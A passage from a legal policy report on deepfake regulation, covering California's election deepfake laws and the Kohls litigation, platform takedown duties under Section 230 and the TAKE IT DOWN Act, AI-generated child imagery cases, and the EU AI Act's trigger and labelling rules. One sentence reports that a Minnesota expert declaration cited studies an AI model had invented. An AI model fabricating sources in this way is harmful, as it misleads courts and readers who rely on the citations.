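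California's AB 2355, also from 2024, is much closer to a pure method-based rule. A political committee must add a line of text to an advertisement if AI generated or substantially altered it and the result looks authentic, even if the ad is neither false nor harmful.

The table shows how these laws apply to three videos. A political committee releases each one without a disclaimer a week before the election, hoping to hurt the candidate. The accurate scene might re-create a vote the candidate cast in a room without cameras.

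| Law | Tool | Slowed-down speech | AI-voiced parody | Accurate AI-generated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (blocked) | Any digital tool | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| California AB 2355 | AI | Not covered | Covered if it seems authentic | Covered |
| Minnesota | Technical means | Arguably covered | Not covered if plainly a joke | Not covered |
| Texas | Any, but video only | Arguably covered | Not covered unless meant to deceive | Not covered |
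| Michigan | AI | Not covered | Not covered if plainly a joke | Not covered |

The slowed speech is a hard case even for laws that also cover media made without AI. A defence lawyer would point out that the candidate did say those words, and a prosecutor would answer that the candidate never slurred them.

### The Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". In it, an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video the same day without mentioning that it was a parody, and his post got over 100 million views. Two days later, California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal".

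On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2839 along with AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, by their own account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The satirical site The Babylon Bee, a blogger named Kelly Chang Rickert, X Corp. and the video platform Rumble later sued too, and the court joined the cases.

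Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 provisionally on October 2, 2024, and permanently on August 29, 2025. California did not appeal the permanent block. Mendez based a separate ruling against AB 2655 on a federal statute about online platforms, and California appealed that ruling.

### When the Constitution protects a lie

The main precedent on lying is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. The six justices disagreed about how strict a test to apply, but all agreed that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. The government can still punish many lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation do.

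Congress responded in 2013 by replacing the ban on lying about medals with a ban on lying about them to get money or some other tangible benefit, which is a kind of fraud.

A deepfake that loses a candidate votes is harder to fit into such a category. California argued that it was punishing knowing falsehoods that tangibly harmed elections. Mendez answered in the 2024 order that the harms mentioned in *Alvarez* were harms recognized in existing legal claims, such as invasion of privacy, and that harm to "electoral integrity" was not among them.

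If the speech is protected, a court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, a test that few laws survive. They presume that the law is unconstitutional unless the state proves that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to election subjects. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. For example, a forged clip of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been legal. The law also treated speakers differently, because candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer and broadcasters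 faced lighter rules.

Comparison with older law also hurt California's case. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed by it, but AB 2839 required neither. The judge thought it also went beyond defamation law, because it covered harm that was only likely and extended to something as vague as electoral prospects. Like AB 2839, defamation law punishes damaging lies and ignores flattering ones, so a one-sided harm condition can't by itself make a law unconstitutional. But defamation is a long-recognised exception to First Amendment protection, and courts are very reluctant to add new ones.

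Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought the state could have relied on fact-checking, rebuttals and existing legal claims such as defamation. He also objected that anyone who received a deceptive post could sue over it, whether or not it had injured them. He thought the required disclaimer didn't solve the law's problems, because it would "kill the joke". According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the disclaimer wouldn't have fitted on Kohls's videos.

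The law was also too vague. California couldn't say whether the Harris video violated it, even though that video had prompted the governor to call for a ban. The harm requirement was supposed to limit the law to dangerous fakes, but it left people unsure which fakes the law covered.

### The best arguments on each side

California had some good arguments. The law required malice and did not cover written lies, so it did not apply to a blogger who wrote a made-up story about a candidate. A forged recording also differs from an ordinary accusation, because voters know that a candidate's opponents exaggerate but may take a recording to be the candidate's own words.

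Timing may be the state's strongest argument. The 2024 order quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion, in which he wrote that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it. On the night before an election there may be no time. But a 120-day ban is much too long to justify on that basis. A ban covering only the last two or three days would have fitted the argument better, though the law would still have needed a clearer definition of harm.

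The challengers' best argument is that the state shouldn't decide what is true in politics. Mendez quoted Justice Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the medals law in his *Alvarez* dissent but warned that it is "perilous" in some settings to let the state decide what is true. The target of a damaging video and the target's allies have the strongest motive to complain about it. In Kohls's case, for example, a governor from the target's party had called for a ban on a video labelled as parody.

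The challengers also disputed that deepfakes do much damage. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) cites their expert Christopher Lucas, who found that deepfakes had small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and political attitudes compared with false text. California's expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers was limited. Both experts thought better media literacy would help. This evidence weakens the case for a ban, but small average effects don't rule out a convincing fake changing the result of a close local race.

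### Platforms and Section 230

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), it required these platforms to let people report deceptive election media, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label media that met the law's definition. Candidates and officials who were dissatisfied with a response could go to court.

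Most of the work would have been checking facts about politicians. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, users upload about 12,000 hours of video to Rumble every day, and Rumble moderates with human reviewers. A reviewer would have needed to find out whether the person in a reported clip had really said the words. California had at least 866 candidates in the 2026 cycle, and the law also covered elected officials, possibly hundreds of thousands of them nationwide. The law set no penalty for removing too much, so a cautious platform would have removed nearly anything doubtful.

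Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck the law down from the bench on August 5, 2025. He explained why later that month. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents states from holding platforms liable as publishers of what their users post. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is something publishers do and that adding a label is much like editing.

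On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers, because it gives them no discretion over whether to remove a post that meets the definition. X Corp. replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice. California also argues that a platform would be liable only for breaking the law, not for publishing. That argument seems weak, because it would apply to any statute that required platforms to delete posts.

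The Section 230 problem arises whether a state law targets how a video was made or the harm it causes. A state law ordering platforms to take down every AI-made video would presumably fail for the same reason, though Section 230 would not prevent Congress from passing one.

California filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on January 12, 2026, in case No. 25-6138. The challengers answered on March 11. A week later, two civil liberties groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) in their support. The court has apparently not ruled yet. It could decide the case on Section 230 alone, but Alliance Defending Freedom has also asked it to hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. If California wins on Section 230, its promise not to enforce AB 2655 against online services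 will lapse, and a court will have to decide the constitutional claims.

### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Kohls also sued Minnesota in September 2024, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Judge Laura Provinzino held in January 2025 that Kohls couldn't challenge the law because it didn't cover his videos, which were plainly parodies. She also threw out a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited studies that an AI model had invented.

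In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, agreed that Franson could sue but had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the court held that a 16-month delay undercut the claim of urgency. Minnesota could therefore keep enforcing its law, but no court had decided whether the law was constitutional.

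X Corp. also sued Minnesota. The judge paused its constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let the company pursue its Section 230 argument, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. In December 2025 she rejected that argument too, again without deciding whether the law was valid. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had no evidence that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an election, so it wasn't at risk under a law that required that intent. The intent requirement therefore limited both platforms' liability and their ability to challenge the law.

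A timely challenge by someone like Franson would be a greater threat to Minnesota's deepfake law. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that banned knowingly false claims about ballot questions.

Challengers have been winning in other states. A federal judge blocked Hawaii's deepfake law in January 2026, and in September another judge blocked Montana's law, but only for the people who had sued. The Montana case involved flyers in which a political committee, Accountability in State Government, used synthetic media to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. Three of the candidates complained, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, and the state's election regulator began investigating.

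The regulator later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge let the case continue. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the ruling let the committee go ahead with the ads it had planned for the November election. Unlike the Harris video, the flyers weren't obviously jokes. A designer could have made the same flyers with ordinary editing software, and the candidates would have had as much reason to object.

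California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so a First Amendment ruling by that court would matter well beyond AB 2655. The decisions so far are by trial judges, and other courts don't have to follow them.

### Taking the harm out of the law

A legislator who wanted to avoid Mendez's objections might start by deleting the words about harm to a candidate. Minnesota and Texas partly do this, since their laws also cover fakes meant to help someone win, which should reduce the viewpoint problem. But a law about influencing elections still regulates speech based on its topic, so a court would probably still apply strict scrutiny.

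A legislature could also drop the election requirement and regulate any realistic AI-made video of a real person. Officials would no longer have to judge whose campaign a video hurts, but the rule would also cover documentary re-enactments and a grandfather's birthday video. A challenger could still argue that the rule is content-based, because deciding whether a video looks real requires judging what it communicates.

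A ban this broad might fail even if courts considered it neutral. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on most yard signs. The Court assumed that the ban favoured no particular message, but objected that it closed off a whole medium of expression. AI-made video is now a cheap way for people without a film crew to comment on politics.

Strict scrutiny also undermines the usual defence of a method-based rule, that its errors are acceptable because it is easy to administer and limits officials' discretion. A court applying strict scrutiny will treat the rule's coverage of harmless videos as needless censorship, and may treat its failure to cover harmful ones as a sign that the state isn't serious about its goal. Saving officials' time rarely justifies these errors. Schauer's argument about limiting discretion is strongest for political speech, where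 American courts are also least tolerant of rules that cover too much or too little.

A short disclosure requirement is more likely than a ban to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political ads to name their sponsor, using a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The AI disclosure in AB 2355 looks similar, and the Kohls litigation didn't challenge it. Mendez himself suggested in 2024 that a labelling requirement might be constitutional if it was narrow enough. But the Court held in 2018 that forcing pregnancy centres to post a notice written by the state changed the content of their speech, and a campaign could argue the same about an AI label.

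Wording about harm can endanger a disclosure law too. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), a judge found that Montana's law discriminated by viewpoint because it required disclaimers only on negative political ads with AI-generated content. A rule that also covered flattering ads would be safer in court, but it would put labels on many harmless ads. It is also unclear how much voters would gain, given evidence that such labels hurt the candidate who used AI but don't make an AI-written argument less persuasive.

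Legislators could instead target a narrower harm. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. An official can check a false polling date against the election calendar without deciding which party is being unfair. The tool used to spread the false date hardly matters under such a rule.

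Even a narrow harm can be hard to prove. In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. In 2025 a jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. But federal regulators had already fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false number, under a law against faking caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. That law requires both a bad intention and a particular method, which phone records can reveal, and it applies whether or not the caller uses AI.

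### How much election deception uses AI

AI seems to have played a small part in election misinformation in 2024, judging by the available counts. Meta said AI-made content was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected examples of misinformation about the US election and found cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) about seven times as often as AI-made fakes. If that ratio were typical, a law limited to AI would cover about one in eight fakes.

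The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, such as campaigns' use of AI to translate a speech or improve their ads. They thought most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI. A rule based only on the tool would therefore have covered many harmless uses and missed most of the deception.

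These counts include only what somebody noticed, and a convincing fake is less likely to be noticed than a clumsy one. They also give a clip with ten views the same weight as one with ten million. The Harris video counts as one item, but Musk's post of it alone got more than 100 million views, some of them probably repeats.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the 2026 midterms. Rijsbosch and colleagues didn't count cheapfakes, so their August 2026 sample can't show whether the ratio has changed. The share made with AI has probably risen since 2024, because generated video is now much cheaper and more convincing. That would make a law limited to AI less under-inclusive, but if campaigns now use AI for ordinary advertising, such a law would also cover more harmless material.

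## Laws on sexual images made or altered by computer

AI may play a small part in election deception, but most deepfakes have been sexual from the start. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace counted about 14,700 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as nonconsensual pornography. Laws against sharing intimate images have done better in court than the election laws, mostly because each image shows a particular person who can say whether they consented.

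### Laws written for photographs

Legislators wrote the first state laws on intimate images with photographs in mind. California's 2013 law covered only people who had taken the picture themselves, so a man who posted a selfie his ex-girlfriend had sent him committed no offence. California closed that gap the next year, but the law still required that the image show the victim's own intimate body parts and that the two people had understood it would stay private. A picture of the victim's face on a stranger's body meets neither condition, since the intimate parts are someone else's and the victim never shared a picture in confidence.

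States closed this gap in different ways. Maryland amended its statute in 2025 to cover AI-generated deepfakes explicitly, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to 12 Nudify AI Websites* (2026). Texas made it a crime in 2023 to produce or distribute a sexually explicit "deep fake video" without the subject's consent. Texas reused the definition from its election law, which left out still pictures and required an intent to deceive, so someone who openly advertised a video as fake could argue that the law didn't apply. Texas added still pictures in 2025.

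Other states wrote laws that describe the resulting image rather than the tool used to make it. Virginia extended its law in 2019 to cover anyone recognisable in an image created or modified to depict them. Florida's 2022 law covers any digital, electronic, mechanical or other alteration that shows a realistic version of an identifiable person, so a prosecutor does not have to establish whether the defendant used a generative model or Photoshop. Under a statute that covered only AI, a defence lawyer could raise that question, even though viewers would see the same picture either way.

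### What the federal law punishes

In October 2023, classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn the students' public social media photos into fake explicit images. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) traces the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) to the outcry that followed. Congress passed the act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

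The Act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person made with software, machine learning, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means". This includes real pictures that have been altered. The image as a whole must also be indistinguishable from an authentic one to a reasonable person. Deleting the reference to AI would change almost nothing, because the last item covers every other digital tool.

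The Act creates one offence for real images and another for forgeries. The table compares them for images of adults.

| | Real image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Condition about the person shown | Could reasonably expect privacy when someone obtained or created the image, and the publisher knew or should have known this | Did not consent to publication |
| Harm | The publisher intended it, or publication caused it | Same |
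| Exclusions | Anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting; matters of public concern | Same |
| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 2 years |
| Maximum prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months |

The first row differs because nobody can expect privacy in a scene that never happened. The offence for forgeries instead depends on consent, which the Act defines as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the making of a picture, or sending it to one other person, doesn't count as consent to its publication. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational.

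For a forged image of someone under 18, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or a sexual motive. The maximum term for publishing is three years. (Images that meet the federal definition of child pornography fall under other, much harsher laws.)

Separating the two offences by method has made it less clear whether victims of forgeries can sue. The Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that it is unclear whether that law covers forgeries. The separate offences suggest that Congress sees forgeries as different, but the Act's definition calls a forgery an "intimate visual depiction", the same term the 2022 law uses.

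The realism condition also does not fully match the harm. An election deepfake causes harm by fooling people, but a student whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture suffers even if they all know it is fake, so an "AI-generated" label hardly helps. A defendant could argue that a prominent label or an obvious flaw makes the picture distinguishable from a real one. If courts accepted that argument, the Act would not cover some harmful images.

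### Consent instead of truth

California's blocked election law, AB 2839, would have required courts to decide whether a video was false and likely to harm a candidate's prospects. A woman can testify about whether she agreed to the publication of an intimate picture. Her political party and whether the picture flatters her are irrelevant. A forged intimate image of a candidate could therefore violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act without anyone having to estimate how many votes the candidate lost because of it.

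The supreme courts of Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld narrow laws on real intimate photographs, even under strict scrutiny, which AB 2839 failed. But those courts relied heavily on privacy, and a forgery reveals nothing private about its subject. Defamation law is also hard to apply if the publisher admits the picture is fake. A government would have to argue that people have a right not to appear in realistic sexual images without their consent, whether or not the images deceive anyone. That seems a good argument, since such images usually add nothing to public debate, but the U.S. Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it.

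### Removal within 48 hours

The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images. Because it is a federal law, Section 230 does not preempt it as it did California's AB 2655.

The person shown, or somebody acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it isn't consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The requester doesn't have to say whether the image is real or forged, and the platform doesn't have to find out. The duty therefore works just as well when somebody has removed the watermark from a generated image.

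The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It doesn't cover email, broadband providers or most sites that choose their own content.

Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this requirement, opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply, according to Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement*. The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per offence.

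Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery does serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The removal duty is indeed much broader than the criminal offence, because the duty has no harm condition and no exception for matters of public concern. A news photograph of a nude protester would probably be outside the offence, but the protester could still ask a social media platform to remove it.

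The penalties also encourage platforms to remove too much. If a platform thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, refusing it carries an expected penalty of up to about $531, while the post may earn a few cents in advertising. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Someone who wants to damage an adult performer's business could exploit this by falsely claiming to act for the performer. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself because of how people treated him online.

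US copyright law has a similar takedown system, but it lets the person who posted the material contest a notice and lets people sue over knowingly false ones. The TAKE IT DOWN Act provides for neither. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, welcomed the criminal offence but warned that people would misuse the takedown process.

The Act's supporters reply that victims need a way to make platforms act. Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* says the duty gives victims some power and children everywhere some protection. Speed matters because people can copy an image faster than a court can hear a case. The wording also gives platforms some room to refuse. The duty covers only intimate images, so a platform can reject a request about an unflattering picture of a clothed politician, and the FTC can act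 only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply".

It makes sense to remove an image before reviewing the request, because a wrongful removal usually takes down one post, whereas an image left up can harm its victim for years. But that doesn't explain why the Act has no later step. Congress could add an appeal after removal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without delaying help for genuine victims.

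### Banning the tool

The removal duty helps only after somebody has published the picture, and the Act doesn't punish a person who makes a forgery of an adult but never publishes it or threatens to. Minnesota has tried to intervene earlier by banning "nudification" technology, and the EU also bans AI systems that generate such material. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block Minnesota's law. Masnick, in *nudify*, condemns both the apps and Grok but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional.

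A ban on a tool is easiest to defend if the tool has few harmless uses. If a website is built to undress people in photographs, that purpose is a very good proxy for harm. A general image model can also do this unless its developer has blocked it, but people use the same model to make millions of innocent pictures. A ban that covers both needs to specify what a developer must do to prevent abuse, or it will punish companies for offering ordinary software.

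### Images of children

For sexual images of children, the way an image is made can itself be the harm. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban distributing such images even when they aren't obscene. Obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material without serious value, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The Court reasoned that making the images involves abusing children, circulating them adds to the injury, and selling them gives people a financial motive for more abuse.

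The Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims rather than control viewers' thoughts.

Congress went further in 1996 and banned computer-generated images that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because *Ferber* had depended on how the images were made and no child had taken part in making the computer-generated ones. Using a computer can therefore help the defence here, whereas a law against AI-made election videos treats it as part of the offence.

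In its 2002 decision, the Court left alone a separate ban on altered photographs of real children. It remarked that such pictures affect those children's interests, and several appeals courts have since upheld the ban. The ban is the closest parallel to the adult rule because both protect an identifiable person whose likeness was misused.

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which bans obscene depictions of minors however they are made and whether or not the child exists. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asks the Supreme Court to review that decision and describes the picture as a hand-drawn cartoon.

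The table shows how the First Amendment applies to each kind of image.

| Image of a minor | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|
| Made with a real child | Government can ban it | Government can ban it |
| Altered picture of an identifiable child | Appeals courts have upheld bans | Federal law bans it; no Supreme Court ruling |
| No real child, obscene | Government can ban it | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
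| No real child, not obscene | Generally protected | Generally protected |

### What AI does to the reasoning

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided the case in the table's third row in August 2026. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images made with the AI model Stable Diffusion, and with sending them to a minor. The prosecutors conceded that the images couldn't be linked to any actual child. A trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court agreed in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

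The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images made abuse seem normal, and that banning them would shrink the market for images of real children. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could overturn that decision. The judges had looked at research on whether viewing such material leads people to offend and found it inconclusive.

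The government's remaining argument has become much stronger since 2002. If generated images look exactly like photographs, prosecutors may struggle to prove that an image shows a real child, and investigators may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The Supreme Court answered in 2002 that the government can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. But Justice Clarence Thomas wrote at the time that a narrow ban might be justified if technology made the existing laws unenforceable. Judge John Lee, who wrote the *Anderegg* opinion, added in a concurrence that some experts think this may have already happened.

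One option is to make the defendant prove how the image was made. Federal law already does this for some realistic computer images, where a defendant can avoid conviction by showing that no actual minor was used. Someone who generated an image could keep the prompts and settings as evidence. This approach puts the burden on the person who knows most about how the image was made, but the Supreme Court said in 2002 that making defendants prove their speech lawful raises serious constitutional difficulties.

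Lee also raised a point that the government hadn't. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators, so a generated image may depend on real abuse even if it shows no real child. Part of *Ferber*'s reasoning would then apply. The connection is weak for a general model whose developer collected billions of pictures without noticing these, since the model also draws on that dataset to generate unrelated images such as landscapes. It is much stronger if somebody deliberately trains a model on abuse images, because that creates new demand for them. Lee thought the record in the case contained too little evidence to settle the matter.

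Most states now have laws on AI-generated images of this kind. A 2025 Texas law covers obscene material that appears to show a child, whether photographed, drawn as a cartoon or AI-generated. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) suggests *Anderegg* could lead to a constitutional test of Texas law. Hayes (2026), in *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reports similar concern about investigations in Missouri. Neither state is in the Seventh Circuit, so the ruling doesn't bind their courts.

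Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and the ruling doesn't protect anyone who possesses images of real children or shares obscene ones. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) joins Lee in asking the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

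## The EU AI Act's mix of triggers by technique, use and effect

American laws on sexual images mostly apply because of what a picture shows. The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, applies first of all because of the software behind a product. A company whose product isn't an AI system has no duties under the Act, however much damage the product does. If the product is an AI system, the duties depend on what people use it for, what it produces and sometimes how the output would affect the people who see it. (General-purpose models have separate rules, including a threshold for training computation.)

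### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. Inference is the key requirement, so the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidelines that also exclude ordinary data processing such as sorting a database, some long-established rules of thumb, and forecasts that only repeat a past average.

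This trigger is broad, but it is still method-based, since it concerns how a program reaches its answer and not how the answer affects anyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules entered by people, among its types of AI system. So some hand-written software is AI under the Act and some isn't, depending roughly on how much reasoning the program does. A vendor whose product is near that boundary has a reason to describe it as simple.

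### Two ways to screen job applicants

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system "high-risk", such as marking exams, judging creditworthiness and recruiting staff. The trigger is the system's intended purpose.

Suppose an insurance company gets 400 applications for 20 jobs. It could buy a model trained on past hiring decisions and use it to score every CV. Or a manager could write a points table, with ten points for a degree, two for each year of experience and minus five for any gap of more than a year, and have a spreadsheet add them up.

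The trained model is an AI system with a use the Act lists, so it is high-risk. The spreadsheet applies a formula that a person wrote, so it almost certainly isn't an AI system and the Act doesn't cover it. Yet the spreadsheet's penalty for employment gaps would count against parents who took time off to raise children, and it could turn away as many good candidates as a biased model would.

Applicants assessed with the spreadsheet still have some protection, because EU discrimination law and the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions apply to both methods. For the model, the AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. The provider must manage the model's risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible, and the insurer must tell applicants that it is using the model.

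The European Parliament and Council justify these extra duties by the risks they see as inherent in AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. The lack of transparency is the strongest reason, because anyone who reads the points table can see the five-point penalty, while a trained model might have the same penalty spread over thousands of numbers. Bias is a weaker reason, because managers can easily write it into a table too.

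The Act also tests for effect at this stage. A provider can take a system out of the high-risk class by documenting its own assessment that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The authorities can ask to see this assessment. A system that profiles people, as a CV scorer does, can't leave the class this way.

None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards and some of the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor of screening software therefore has a reason to release it before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

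### Practices that the Act bans

Article 5 bans some practices outright. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) mentions manipulating or exploiting people, social scoring, and inferring emotions at work or in education. These bans have applied since February 2025 to companies that offer or use such systems.

The Act's bans have different triggers. The ban on manipulation applies only if a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on inferring emotions applies to systems used for that purpose in a workplace or educational institution, whether or not they cause harm, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. A call centre breaks this ban if it uses software to guess from employees' voices whether they are bored, even if nobody loses pay and the company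 told everyone about the software. The Act does not cover a supervisor who listens in and makes the same guess without AI.

### Marks for machines to read

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires, among other things, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. For media, the provider, usually the company that offers the generator, must mark the output so that software can recognise it. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the generator professionally, must visibly label some of it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both duties with dozens of examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

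The provider's duty to mark generated content covers images, audio, video and text, and it comes close to a pure method-based rule. It applies whether or not the content deceives anyone, so a generated picture of a dragon needs a mark just as a forged speech does. The provider must also make sure that people who encounter the file can detect the mark. The marking technique must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' techniques, as far as current technology allows, and providers may take cost into account.

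Even here the European Commission narrowed the rule to fit its purpose. The Commission reasons that marking exists to protect people from deception, so it needn't cover output that people don't read or rely on. Computer code, single words, icons and messages between machines don't need a mark. A manufacturer can leave AI-made engineering drawings unmarked if only a few of its own staff are meant to see them.

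The Act also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. The European Commission's list of exempt edits includes removing dust spots, so the photographers who objected when Meta labelled their retouched pictures would probably approve. The list also includes correcting red-eye, reducing noise, translating a text and turning a black-and-white picture into colour. Inserting or removing a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning, as does changing someone's skin colour. Slight darkening is exempt, but extreme darkening that alters a picture's message isn't.

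Minor adjustments to playback speed are exempt too, which matters for the slowed speech from the start of this report. If somebody slowed it with an AI tool, the exemption shouldn't apply, because making a sober candidate seem drunk plainly changes the meaning. But the provider has to build the marking into the tool before anyone uses it, and slowing a speech by a quarter is technically the same operation as slowing a cooking lesson by that much, so a cautious provider will mark both. Anthropic's text watermark already marks more than it has to under the exemption, since it stays in translations.

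### When a picture is a "deep fake"

The visible label requirement covers much less. A deployer must label an image, audio clip or video only if it is a "deep fake", which the Act defines with four criteria.

The content must appreciably resemble a person, object, place, entity or event, a list that excludes almost nothing, though it needn't be an exact copy. The subject must also be "existing", which the European Commission takes to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a lifelike picture of an invented nurse can qualify. This reading stretches the word, and a court might reject it, but a rule limited to real people would not cover an invented eyewitness to a real war.

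The remaining criterion is that the content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This is a test of effect, because it depends on what a viewer would believe. Unlike the Texas election law, it doesn't require intent to deceive. It doesn't require harm either. In one of the Commission's examples, a company makes a realistic AI video of its chief executive congratulating the staff on a good year. The video is a deep fake even if the chief executive approved the wording.

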